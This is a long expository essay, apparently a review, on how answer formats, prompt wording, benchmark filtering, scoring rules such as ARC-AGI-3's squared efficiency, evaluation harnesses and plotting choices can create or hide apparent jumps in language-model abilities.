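If k rises steadily over five models, from 40 to 45, 50, 55 and 60%, while f is 0, 0, 10, 90 and 100%, the scores are 25, 25, 29, 62 and 70%. The fourth model's knowledge is only five percentage points greater than the third's, but its score jumps from 29 to 62%, which looks as if it has suddenly learned the subject. If the model has to write the letter itself, the curve may start below chance, because a reply without a valid letter counts as wrong.

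Replacing accuracy with the Brier score would not reveal the cause of a jump, because probabilities over letters also stay uninformative while f is zero. A jump on MMLU that remains under the Brier score, such as the one Du and colleagues found, could therefore come from learning the format, the subjects or both. Comparing the letter curve with a cloze curve is a better check. If the cloze score rose first, the models had at least some of the knowledge before the letter score jumped.

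Model developers already allow for this difference. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models, follows the OLMES standard. Testers try both formats and keep the better result, because smaller base models need the cloze format. The resulting curve can switch formats partway along, so a bend at that point may not reflect a change in knowledge. For MMLU, the OLMo team used only letters, because all the models it compared did much better with them. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) tracked scores in both formats during the training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model and concluded that cloze was the more reliable measure of progress.

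*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the MMLU scores of the Yi and Qwen models changed by nearly 20 points on average between the two formats. It also cites Bi and colleagues, who added multiple-choice questions to a model's training data. The model's MMLU score rose significantly, but it did no better on tasks in other formats. A developer can therefore raise an MMLU curve, or make it rise earlier, by training a model on multiple-choice questions.

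The cloze format is not a neutral measure of knowledge for every benchmark either. It hides the options, so a question such as "Which of these is made from cacao seeds?" loses part of its meaning. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports that the higher-scoring format depends on the task and is the same for nearly all the models tested.

### One set of facts in six formats

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) measured how far the format can move the onset within a single training run. They tested 230 simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in six formats at 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They defined a format's onset as the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieved at least a quarter of the facts.

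The onset came at 70,000 training steps when the model had to continue a sentence ("The capital city of France is") or fill in a blank, at 85,000 steps for an open question, and at 99,000 for a choice among four numbered options. For a negated question, which asked the model to pick the city that is *not* the capital, the onset came at 868,000 steps. For judging whether a statement was true, the onset came only after the main phase of training, during a later stage with long texts. Someone who used only negated questions would date the model's knowledge to about twelve times as many training steps as someone who used unfinished sentences.

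The smaller differences are weak evidence, because the checkpoints were about 14,000 steps apart and the onsets at 70,000, 85,000 and 99,000 steps fall on neighbouring checkpoints. Elhelo and colleagues rescaled each probability so that chance was 0 and certainty was 1, and counted retrieval as reliable when the average was above 0.6. This corresponds to a raw probability of 0.6 for an unfinished sentence, 0.7 with four options and 0.8 with two. The negated and true-or-false questions therefore needed a higher raw probability, which may account for some of their delay.

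Learning a new format does not always let a model retrieve the facts it can already retrieve in another. Elhelo and colleagues examined cases in which the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and had reached the onset of another. In 48% of these cases, it still failed to retrieve that fact in the other format. In similar models, they also found small sets of components that mattered mainly for one fact in one format. In a representative test, on the official languages of countries, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29 to 89%, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, by at most 8%. Knowledge in these models therefore seems to be partly tied to the format of the question, so a test in one format cannot establish a single point at which that knowledge appeared.

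### Why small models lose more

Developmental psychologists have long faced a similar problem. A young child may fail a test of some ability because of what psychologists call task demands, such as a confusing question or too much to remember. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that these demands would lower weak models' scores more than strong models'. If so, a demanding test exaggerates the difference between small and large models and makes the ability seem to emerge at a larger scale.

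Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on easier and more demanding versions of four tasks. For grammar, the easier version checked whether a model gave a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The demanding version showed the model both sentences, asked which was more grammatical, and required "1" or "2" as the answer. For word prediction, the easier version measured the probability the model gave to the next word, while the demanding version asked the model in words what would come next. For number patterns and trick questions, the easier version measured the probabilities of given answers, and the demanding version had the model write its own.

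The gap between the versions tended to shrink as models grew, and this trend was statistically significant for every task except the trick questions. The gap did not shrink in the Pythia family, perhaps because those models had much less training data. In ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, performance on the easier versions of number patterns and word prediction also rose earlier in training. Hu and Frank conclude that the scale at which an ability appears depends partly on how well the model handles the test's other demands.

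For the tasks with right and wrong answers, the gap was measured in log odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is accuracy. The 10-point gap between 50% and 60% is 0.41 in log odds, while the 5-point gap between 90% and 95% is 0.75. Whether a gap shrinks with scale can therefore depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or log odds.

Choosing among options was the easier condition in Hu and Frank's study, but Elhelo and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B learned to do it later than completing a sentence. The results differ because the test used by Elhelo and colleagues also required the model to connect an answer with a number. Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of written-out answers, as the cloze format does, so their test did not add this demand.

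### Easy and hard questions with opposite trends

A benchmark's average score can stay flat while scores on its easy and hard questions change substantially in ways that offset each other. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. On the easiest questions, performance rose with scale, fell, and then rose again. On the hardest, it fell and then rose. These trends roughly cancelled out until training compute reached about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Beyond that point, performance improved on both groups and the average rose steeply.

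An invented example with two equal groups of questions shows the effect. The figures are the average probability of the right option, in per cent:

| Model, by size | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 | 44 | 8 | 26 |
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 26 |
| 5 | 56 | 30 | 43 |
| 6 | 76 | 48 | 62 |

Over the first four models, the average changes by one point, while each group changes by up to 14 points. The average stays nearly flat because the groups' changes cancel out. This doesn't explain why both groups rise together afterwards, which might be due to a skill that both groups of questions require.

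For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to solve a simpler task that leads them to the wrong answer. One MMLU question asks the test-taker to complete the sentence "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". The smaller models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the sentence said "does" instead of "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but ignores the negation will do worse on this question than one that guesses. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, but they do not test this explanation.

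Their sorting method allows a less interesting explanation, because it counts a question as easy if small models favoured the right option for any reason, including luck. One of the "easiest" questions in MMLU asks what proportion of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which the smaller models are unlikely to have known. Another example suggests that the questions hardly affected some of these models' answers. Pythia's 70-million-parameter version gave options A to D probabilities of 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.48 both on a question about moral behaviour and on one about the pass mark of an algebra test.

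A change in a model's preference for certain letters can raise its scores on some multiple-choice questions and lower them on others, even if it knows none of the answers. A stronger preference helps on questions where the favoured letter is right and hurts on the rest, and a weaker one does the reverse. If the right answers are evenly spread over the letters, the average stays at chance. The probability Pythia gave to "chocolate" as the product of cacao seeds fell from 0.71 at 160 million parameters to 0.32 at 1 billion. The drop probably doesn't reflect lost knowledge, and a change in letter preference could explain it.

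Wu and Lo did not find the pattern on three benchmarks where performance improves steadily with scale. This comparison cannot rule out an effect of the sorting, because even small models know some of the answers on such benchmarks, so guessing matters less. When Wu and Lo used accuracy instead of their continuous score, the hardest groups no longer showed a clear U-shape and stayed close to zero. That is far below chance, so the small models must have shared their mistakes, whether because the options were misleading or because the models favored certain answer letters. When Wu and Lo used the probability of the right option without restricting the comparison to the listed options, the reversals vanished on two of the three benchmarks they checked, arithmetic and questions in Persian. The opposite trends on those two benchmarks therefore depend on that restriction, which also weakened the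 correlations with compute.

Performance can be changing even when the average is flat. It is much less certain that opposite trends cause many of the reported jumps. Wu and Lo studied six multiple-choice tasks with reported jumps, and they acknowledge that some such tasks may not show the pattern.

### Worked examples and intermediate steps

The prompt can also affect whether an ability appears. Wei and colleagues extended the word "emergent" to prompting and training techniques that have no effect, or reduce performance, until models reach a certain scale. Their best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples and the model writes out its own intermediate steps before answering. On mathematical word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more.

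Such a threshold can result from gradual improvement. Suppose a problem takes four steps, every step must be right, and a model that answers directly succeeds 10% of the time. If the model gets each step right 50% of the time, writing out the steps lowers its success rate to 6%. At 60% accuracy per step the success rate is 13%, and at 90% it is 66%. Writing out the steps starts to help when per-step accuracy passes 56%, even if nothing inside the model changes abruptly at that point. Direct answers would normally improve with scale too, which would move the threshold.

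The survey's figures show that the compute at which intermediate steps start to help depends heavily on how a model learns to write them. When researchers trained a model to write out eight-digit addition, the steps already helped at about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute that chain-of-thought prompting needed on word problems. The tasks differ, so the ratio does not measure the effect of training alone. The threshold also varied for instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. In one study it hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but other researchers soon produced the same ability in smaller models of a different design. Developers now routinely train reasoning models to work through intermediate steps, so these thresholds are out of date.

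Lu and colleagues (2023) went further and attributed most emergent abilities to the worked examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, the study tested four model families on 22 tasks. Without worked examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing, and only two tasks showed emergence, one about Hindu mythology and one about the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the other jumps came from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If many tasks depend on this skill, models could appear to gain all of those abilities at once when they acquire it.

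The experiment cannot fully separate the skill from familiarity with the format, because worked examples also show a model what an answer should look like. Berti and colleagues object that later models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, perform far better on reasoning tasks, so the study provides little evidence about what current systems can do without examples.

More recent work supports the narrower claim that a jump can depend on in-context learning. Berti and colleagues report an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued the training of Llama 2, a mainly English model with 7 billion parameters, on Basque text. They trained one version only on Basque and another on a mix that included 20% English. Both ended up predicting Basque text almost equally well, but the mixed version gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while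 the other never improved sharply. A separate test with symbols instead of words showed that training on Basque alone had almost destroyed the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, while the mixed version kept over 94% of it. The jump therefore depended on a skill that the loss on Basque text did not measure.

Elhelo and colleagues partly explain why chain-of-thought reasoning can uncover knowledge that a model doesn't show when asked directly. When they switched off the components that a model used for a fact in one format, reasoning before the answer recovered most of the lost accuracy. When they instead switched off the components for the other formats, accuracy fell more with reasoning than with direct answering. A model that writes out steps can apparently reach a fact through formats other than the one in the question.

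Exact wording still affects how recent models score. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark prompts without changing the right answer, for example by adding typos, extra characters or irrelevant context. A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. The most damaging typos or spacing changes lowered every model's average score across six multiple-choice benchmarks by 6 to 10%, including those of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

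Some changes affected certain model sizes much more than others. When Romanou and colleagues padded the prompts with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks, the worst padding reduced Llama 3.1's performance by about 22% at 8 billion parameters and 11% at 70 billion. Such padding makes the improvement from the smaller model to the larger look bigger than it does with clean prompts. In the Qwen family, the losses were 7% at 4 billion parameters, 16% at 8 billion and 5% at 32 billion, so the wrong padding could flatten the curve between 4 and 8 billion parameters and then make it rise abruptly between 8 and 32 billion.

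## Tests made of questions that current models fail

Scores depend on which questions test designers choose, as well as on answer formats and prompts. Many recent benchmarks keep a question only if the best available models get it wrong. Scores on such a test start near zero, or near chance if it is multiple-choice, however capable the models already are.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built the 2021 benchmark TruthfulQA partly in this way. Its 817 questions are meant to draw out popular misconceptions. Lin and colleagues tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded most of those it got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. No GPT-3 model beat chance on the benchmark. DeepMind's smaller Gopher models did not either, but the largest scored more than 20 points above chance, which is why Wei and colleagues count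 performance on TruthfulQA as an emergent ability.

The filter makes that comparison unfair to GPT-3. Suppose two models each get 60% of a pool of questions right, and their errors are unrelated. If designers remove every question the first model got right, it scores 0% on the rest, while the second still scores 60%. Real models share many errors, so the distortion is usually smaller, but a model that wasn't used for the filtering still has an advantage over an equally skilled model that was.

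### The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, so their scores hardly distinguished them, a problem called saturation. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded with *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 much harder questions written by nearly 1,000 experts in over a hundred subjects. Experts had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A short-answer question went forward only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Human reviewers chose the final set from these.

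The first published scores ranged from 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 13.4% for its o3-mini, which took only the questions without images. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design". About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice with five or more options, so random guessing on those would earn up to 4.8% of the total. Four of the eight models scored less than that. Phan and colleagues attribute the scores above zero to chance variation between attempts, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

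Keeping only the questions that models fail can also lower the highest score a model can reach, because models fail questions whose official answer is wrong. For example, suppose 2% of the proposed questions have a wrong official answer. If models fail all of these and 17% of the other questions, the flawed questions make up about 11% of those that pass the filter. Reviewers will catch some of them, but even a model that answers every question correctly will be marked wrong on any that remain.

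### How difficulty shapes the curve

A standard model from the theory of human exams shows how the choice of questions affects the curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (skill − difficulty)))

Skill and difficulty are on the same scale, and the parameter a determines how sharply the chance of a right answer rises as skill passes difficulty. With a = 2, a model gets a question right 12% of the time if its skill is one unit below the question's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and 88% if its skill is one unit above. If every question is equally difficult, the score therefore rises from 12% to 50% to 88% as skill grows steadily, and the next unit of skill adds only ten points.

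Scores rise more gradually on a test that mixes easy and hard questions. In the table below, the middle test has equal numbers of questions at difficulties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. To make the test in the last column, the designers give each of these questions once to a model with skill 3 and keep only those it fails.

| Skill | All questions at difficulty 3 | Difficulties 1 to 5 | Difficulties 1 to 5, after filtering |
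|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 13% | 1% |
| 2 | 12% | 30% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 88% | 70% | 45% |
| 5 | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| 6 | 100% | 97% | 95% |

Without the filter, each of the first four steps adds 17 to 20 points. With it, the first step adds 5 points and the fourth adds 31, although skill grows by the same amount each time. The filter removes most of the easier questions, so progress at low skill hardly raises the score. The model used for filtering scores zero on the attempt that selects the questions, but 20% if it takes the test again, because it failed some of them by bad luck. Several models did the filtering for Humanity's Last Exam, which would lower the starting score.

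### Putting many tests on one scale

A test is informative only while scores are well away from its floor and ceiling. Combined indexes get around this limit by linking tests of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, fits the logistic formula to scores on many benchmarks. Each AI model has one skill number, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, all set to the values that best reproduce the scores.

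Two tests can be linked through models that have taken both. Suppose a = 2 for both an easy and a hard test. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its skill equals that test's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, so its skill is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's. Model C scores 88% on the hard test, so it is three units above A, even if the two never took the same test. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary and are set by convention.

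On this scale, a hard new benchmark doesn't make models look worse, because the fit attributes their low scores to its difficulty. This makes an index better suited than a single test to finding trend breaks (lasting changes in the rate of progress). However, the method assumes that one number can describe a model's skill and that a benchmark stays equally difficult over time. If developers train on similar questions, or testers give newer models better tools, the index records the gain as skill. The method also assumes that scores follow the logistic curve, but scores on a benchmark with many errors in its answer key would depart from that curve near the top.

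### ARC-AGI-2, from 3% to 95.8%

The ARC-AGI benchmarks have produced some of the steepest recent score curves. François Chollet introduced the first in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new one. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that require several steps of reasoning.

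OpenAI's o3 scored up to 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2, according to test results quoted in spring 2025 in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. In December 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had the highest ARC-AGI-2 score, 37.6%, of the commercial models verified by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests. ARC Prize lists 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

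The scores are compatible with steady progress, although the percentages make it seem to accelerate, with a gain of 35 points from May to December 2025 and 55 points over the next seven months. In the logistic model, if all questions are about equally difficult, log odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), rise in a straight line with skill. The scores for May 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 correspond to log odds of −3.5, −0.5 and 2.5, a rise of three in each period. Three scores from different developers' models cannot prove that progress was steady, especially since 3% is an upper limit for o3.

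Steady progress on the test may also come partly from training aimed at it. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) argues that developers could have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles use. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but it does not show how much that material raised the score.

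### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player receives no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Games have several levels, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For level l, let h be the human baseline and a the player's number of actions. Then

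level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

game score = Σ (l · level score) / Σ l

with zero for unfinished levels. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the total is the average over all games. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. (The paper's formula applies the cap to h/a before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but its text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15.)

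A player who finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores (1/2)², or 25%. If the same player finishes only the first three of five levels, the score is (1 + 2 + 3)/15 · 25%, or 10%. Without the square, the scores would be 50% and 20%.

Squaring efficiency and weighting the levels can together make scores rise steeply when progress is steady. Suppose five successive models finish one, two, three, four and five levels of a five-level game, with 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of human efficiency. They score 0.3, 3, 14, 43 and 100%. The last step adds 57 points, although levels completed and efficiency each rise by a constant amount from one model to the next.

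The foundation also stops a run when the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level. By then, the level can be worth no more than 4%, so the *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible. That is true for a strong model, but the four models in the paper's launch table scored only between 0.1% and 0.5%. An agent that needed ten times the human number of actions on every level would score 1% without the cut-off, twice the best of those scores, but 0% with it.

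The ARC-AGI-3 metric gives partial credit: a player with 70% of the baseline's efficiency scores 49%, and the baseline is now the median player. *momom2's Shortform* therefore goes too far in calling the metric "close to a binary" test of whether a system matches the best human. The baseline was stricter at launch, when the second-best of ten testers set it, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced the change to the median and put its effect at half a percentage point. The effect could be much larger for models near human efficiency. If the second-best person needed 80 actions and the median person 100, a model that took 100 would have scored 64% under the old rule and would score 100% under the new one.

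Momom2's complaint about the human baseline is stronger. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two testers finished each one. In ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The two-person rule also lets some very hard games through by luck, as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues about a similar rule for ARC-AGI-2. If only one person in ten can finish a game, at least two of ten testers will finish it 26% of the time. Comparing "100%" for humans with "under 1%" for AI therefore overstates the gap between a model and a typical person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

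### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the test set-up, especially on what a model can remember between moves. The standard set-up is the same for every developer's models. It discards a model's private reasoning after each move and passes on only the notes the model chose to write. The alternative uses the developer's own memory features, which keep the reasoning and summarise old material when the record grows too long. These are scores on private games, with the month of the result:

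| Model | Standard set-up | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra without specifying the set-up, but these cannot be standard scores. Fable 5.2 is ahead on the standard set-up and GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead on the other, so even their ranking depends on the set-up.

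The most widely repeated comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that this comparison mixes the two set-ups. With both models on the standard one, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a gain of 55 points in about two months. Switching GPT-6 Astra to the developer's memory features adds another 37 points. With those features, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning setting was "none", well above its best standard score.

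The set-up's effect depends on the model, so there is no single correct way to divide the total rise between them. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and found that the two memory settings raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. If the set-up had changed before the model, the set-up might have accounted for about 25 points of the rise instead of 37, although the public games are easier and the figures are not strictly comparable.

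Each set-up also measures something slightly different. OpenAI complained that the standard one forced its model to work out the game again at every move. Human testers could remember their own reasoning, which supports the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that only a common set-up allows fair comparisons, and that a future general intelligence should cope with the standard conditions. A standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself, which is a useful skill but a different one from working out how a game works.

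More elaborate set-ups raised scores before GPT-6 appeared. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. With this set-up, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games in July 2026. The researchers used Fable to rerun games that Opus had played badly and counted the better score, which inflates the result somewhat. Even so, existing models could finish nearly all the public games before any model did well on the standard test.

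*ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one variant of a public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a set-up that researchers had designed around three other public games. In a different game, it scored 0% with or without the set-up. Part of the gain from a purpose-built set-up can therefore come from its designers' knowledge of what the games require. This objection applies less to OpenAI's memory settings, which the company also uses in ordinary products.

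### Separating skill from the other causes

The scoring rule is the easiest cause to isolate, because ARC Prize keeps records of the moves, and anyone with them could rescore the same runs by levels completed or by h/a instead of its square. ARC Prize has reported that leading models show a "binary-like pattern", in which a model that works out a game usually plays it about as efficiently as people do. If so, most of the rise comes from finishing more levels, and the square matters less than the worked example suggests. The easier human baseline probably explains little of GPT-6 Astra's result either. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used on average 52% fewer actions per level than the median player, so it would often have beaten a second-best player too.

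To isolate the effect of the set-up, testers need to run old and new models under both conditions on the same private games. ARC Prize did this for GPT-6 Astra and now plans to publish both scores for new models. The comparison still lacks an older model, such as Opus 4.6, run with modern memory features.

Targeted training is harder to detect. The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones and checks that no two games are too similar, which makes simple memorization unlikely. But a developer could train a model on thousands of other unfamiliar grid games. The best check would be new games in a different style, built after the model's training ended. If a model does well on ARC-AGI-3 but poorly on the new games, much of its gain was specific to the benchmark.

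ARC Prize's own results also raise doubts about treating skill as a single number. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they score 72.4% and 2.6%. A difference in set-up may explain part of this gap. Apart from that, the two models are similarly skilled at static puzzles but differ greatly at games, and a combined index would average over that difference.

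The rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam has the same uncertainties. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The original paper reports 8.0% for o1 and mentions no tools. Testing both models with and without tools would show how much the tools contribute. Most of the questions have also been public since early 2025, so later models may have been trained on them. Phan and colleagues kept a private set of questions for this reason, and a large gap between public and private scores would reveal such training. Filtering out questions that models could already answer explains why scores began so low, but not why they rose. It also makes the rise look more dramatic, because a broad exam with easier questions would have given o1 credit for much of what it already knew.

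### Why designers still want hard tests

A test that every model passes cannot show which model is better. ARC Prize lists ten entries since June 2026 with exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and those that also have an ARC-AGI-3 score range from 35% to 100% on that test. In the logistic model, the information one question gives about a model's skill is proportional to P · (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. This product is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.02 when it is 98%, so designers need harder questions to measure models as they improve. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. ARC-AGI-3 saturated in less than six months with OpenAI's memory features.

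The designers of the ARC series have a further reason to use questions that models fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the goal as tests that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a low score points to something people can do and machines cannot. People find the tests manageable but not trivial, with the average person scoring 66% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. ARC-AGI-1 is the best evidence that this approach can work. Its puzzles date from 2019, so nobody could have chosen them to defeat the language models of 2023, yet those models did badly on them while their scores on other benchmarks rose. Scores climbed only when developers combined models with extra training or reasoning at test time. The long period of low scores reflected a real weakness, but nobody can infer the same from the low first scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

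By the same formula, a question that models get right 2% of the time is as uninformative as one they get right 98% of the time. A new test made of questions that models fail therefore provides little information until models start to pass it. A test with questions at many levels of difficulty would show progress earlier, but its designers would have to keep some that current models can already answer.

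## What performance is plotted against, and how many training runs lie behind each point

To see whether scores jump, researchers plot them against at least five variables: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, training compute, loss, and release date. The same models' scores can jump when plotted against one variable and rise gradually when plotted against another. Each point usually comes from a single training run, so a jump between two points may be partly luck.

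### Parameters, compute and release dates

Parameter counts are easy to obtain, but they don't reflect how long a model trained or on what data. Du and colleagues note that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, which they attribute to more training text and better filtering. Plotting only these two models by parameter count would show MMLU scores falling as size increases.

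Wei and colleagues plotted performance against training compute, which combines parameters and data but can put very different models at the same point on the axis. At about six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and so does training one with 2 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. One of them will usually have the lower loss. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that developers were probably not yet training models in the best way. If so, some of the compute was wasted, and the thresholds they reported are higher than necessary.

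Outsiders don't know the training compute of many recent models, so charts often use release date instead. A table of 2026 models from Epoch AI gives a training compute of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but none for GPT-5.4 Pro or Grok 4.3. Release date combines the effects of larger training runs, better data, new methods and longer reasoning at test time, so a steep rise over time is not evidence about scale. Epoch AI found that the top score on its combined index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Much of the recent rise therefore comes from reasoning models, and a plot against training compute alone would not explain it.

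### Logarithmic axes and missing sizes

Most published curves have a logarithmic horizontal axis, and Better Programming's *There are no “emergent abilities” in LLMs* attributes the jumps to this choice. Its example has one data point at each power of ten from 10 to 10¹⁴, with a score proportional to scale. The points form a straight line on a linear axis, but a logarithmic axis spaces them evenly, so nine-tenths of the total rise appears in the last step.

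Wei replied by replotting one of the survey's graphs on a linear axis, where the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was harder to read but still visible. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show how a jump can appear on either axis. Accuracy rose from 1% to 8% between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, or 1.1 points per billion, and then to 80% at 175 billion, or 0.4 points per billion. On a linear axis, the curve is therefore steepest between 6.7 and 13 billion. On a logarithmic axis, it is steepest between 13 and 175 billion, where accuracy rose by 64 points per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 24 between 6.7 and 13 billion. The blog post's argument would work only if scores were proportional to scale. These are not, so changing the axis moved the jump to a different pair of models without removing it.

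Wei also defends the logarithmic axis by arguing that developers scale up models by multiplication. PaLM's three versions have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each about eight times the size of the one before, and LaMDA's sizes roughly double. This is a good reason to use a logarithmic axis when asking what the next model will be able to do, but a linear axis is better for showing what an extra billion parameters adds.

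Another of Wei's checks is weaker. Critics had asked why the vertical axis should be linear when the horizontal one is logarithmic. Wei answered that the curve keeps its shape on a logarithmic vertical axis if one plots the error rate instead of accuracy, which is often zero and so has no logarithm. But when accuracy rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the error rate falls only from 99.9% to 99%. That change is too small to see on either kind of axis, so the curve looks flat even if the small models improved tenfold.

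The gaps between model sizes matter more than the type of axis. Suppose accuracy depends on size as follows:

| Parameters (billions) | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1% | 3% | 8% | 18% | 38% | 62% | 82% |

A developer who trains all seven models sees accuracy change by at most 24 points from one model to the next, but a developer who trains only the models with 8, 64 and 512 billion parameters, roughly PaLM's spacing, sees it jump from 18% to 82%.

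Critics argue that every curve must look smooth if enough model sizes are tested, since nobody expects a model with 1,000,000 parameters to guess at random and one with 1,000,001 to be right 90% of the time. Wei agrees in theory, but answers that such closely spaced models do not exist, and that a smooth curve could still be flat up to some size and then rise, in which case extending the flat part would not predict the rise. According to Wei, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from a model with half the compute.

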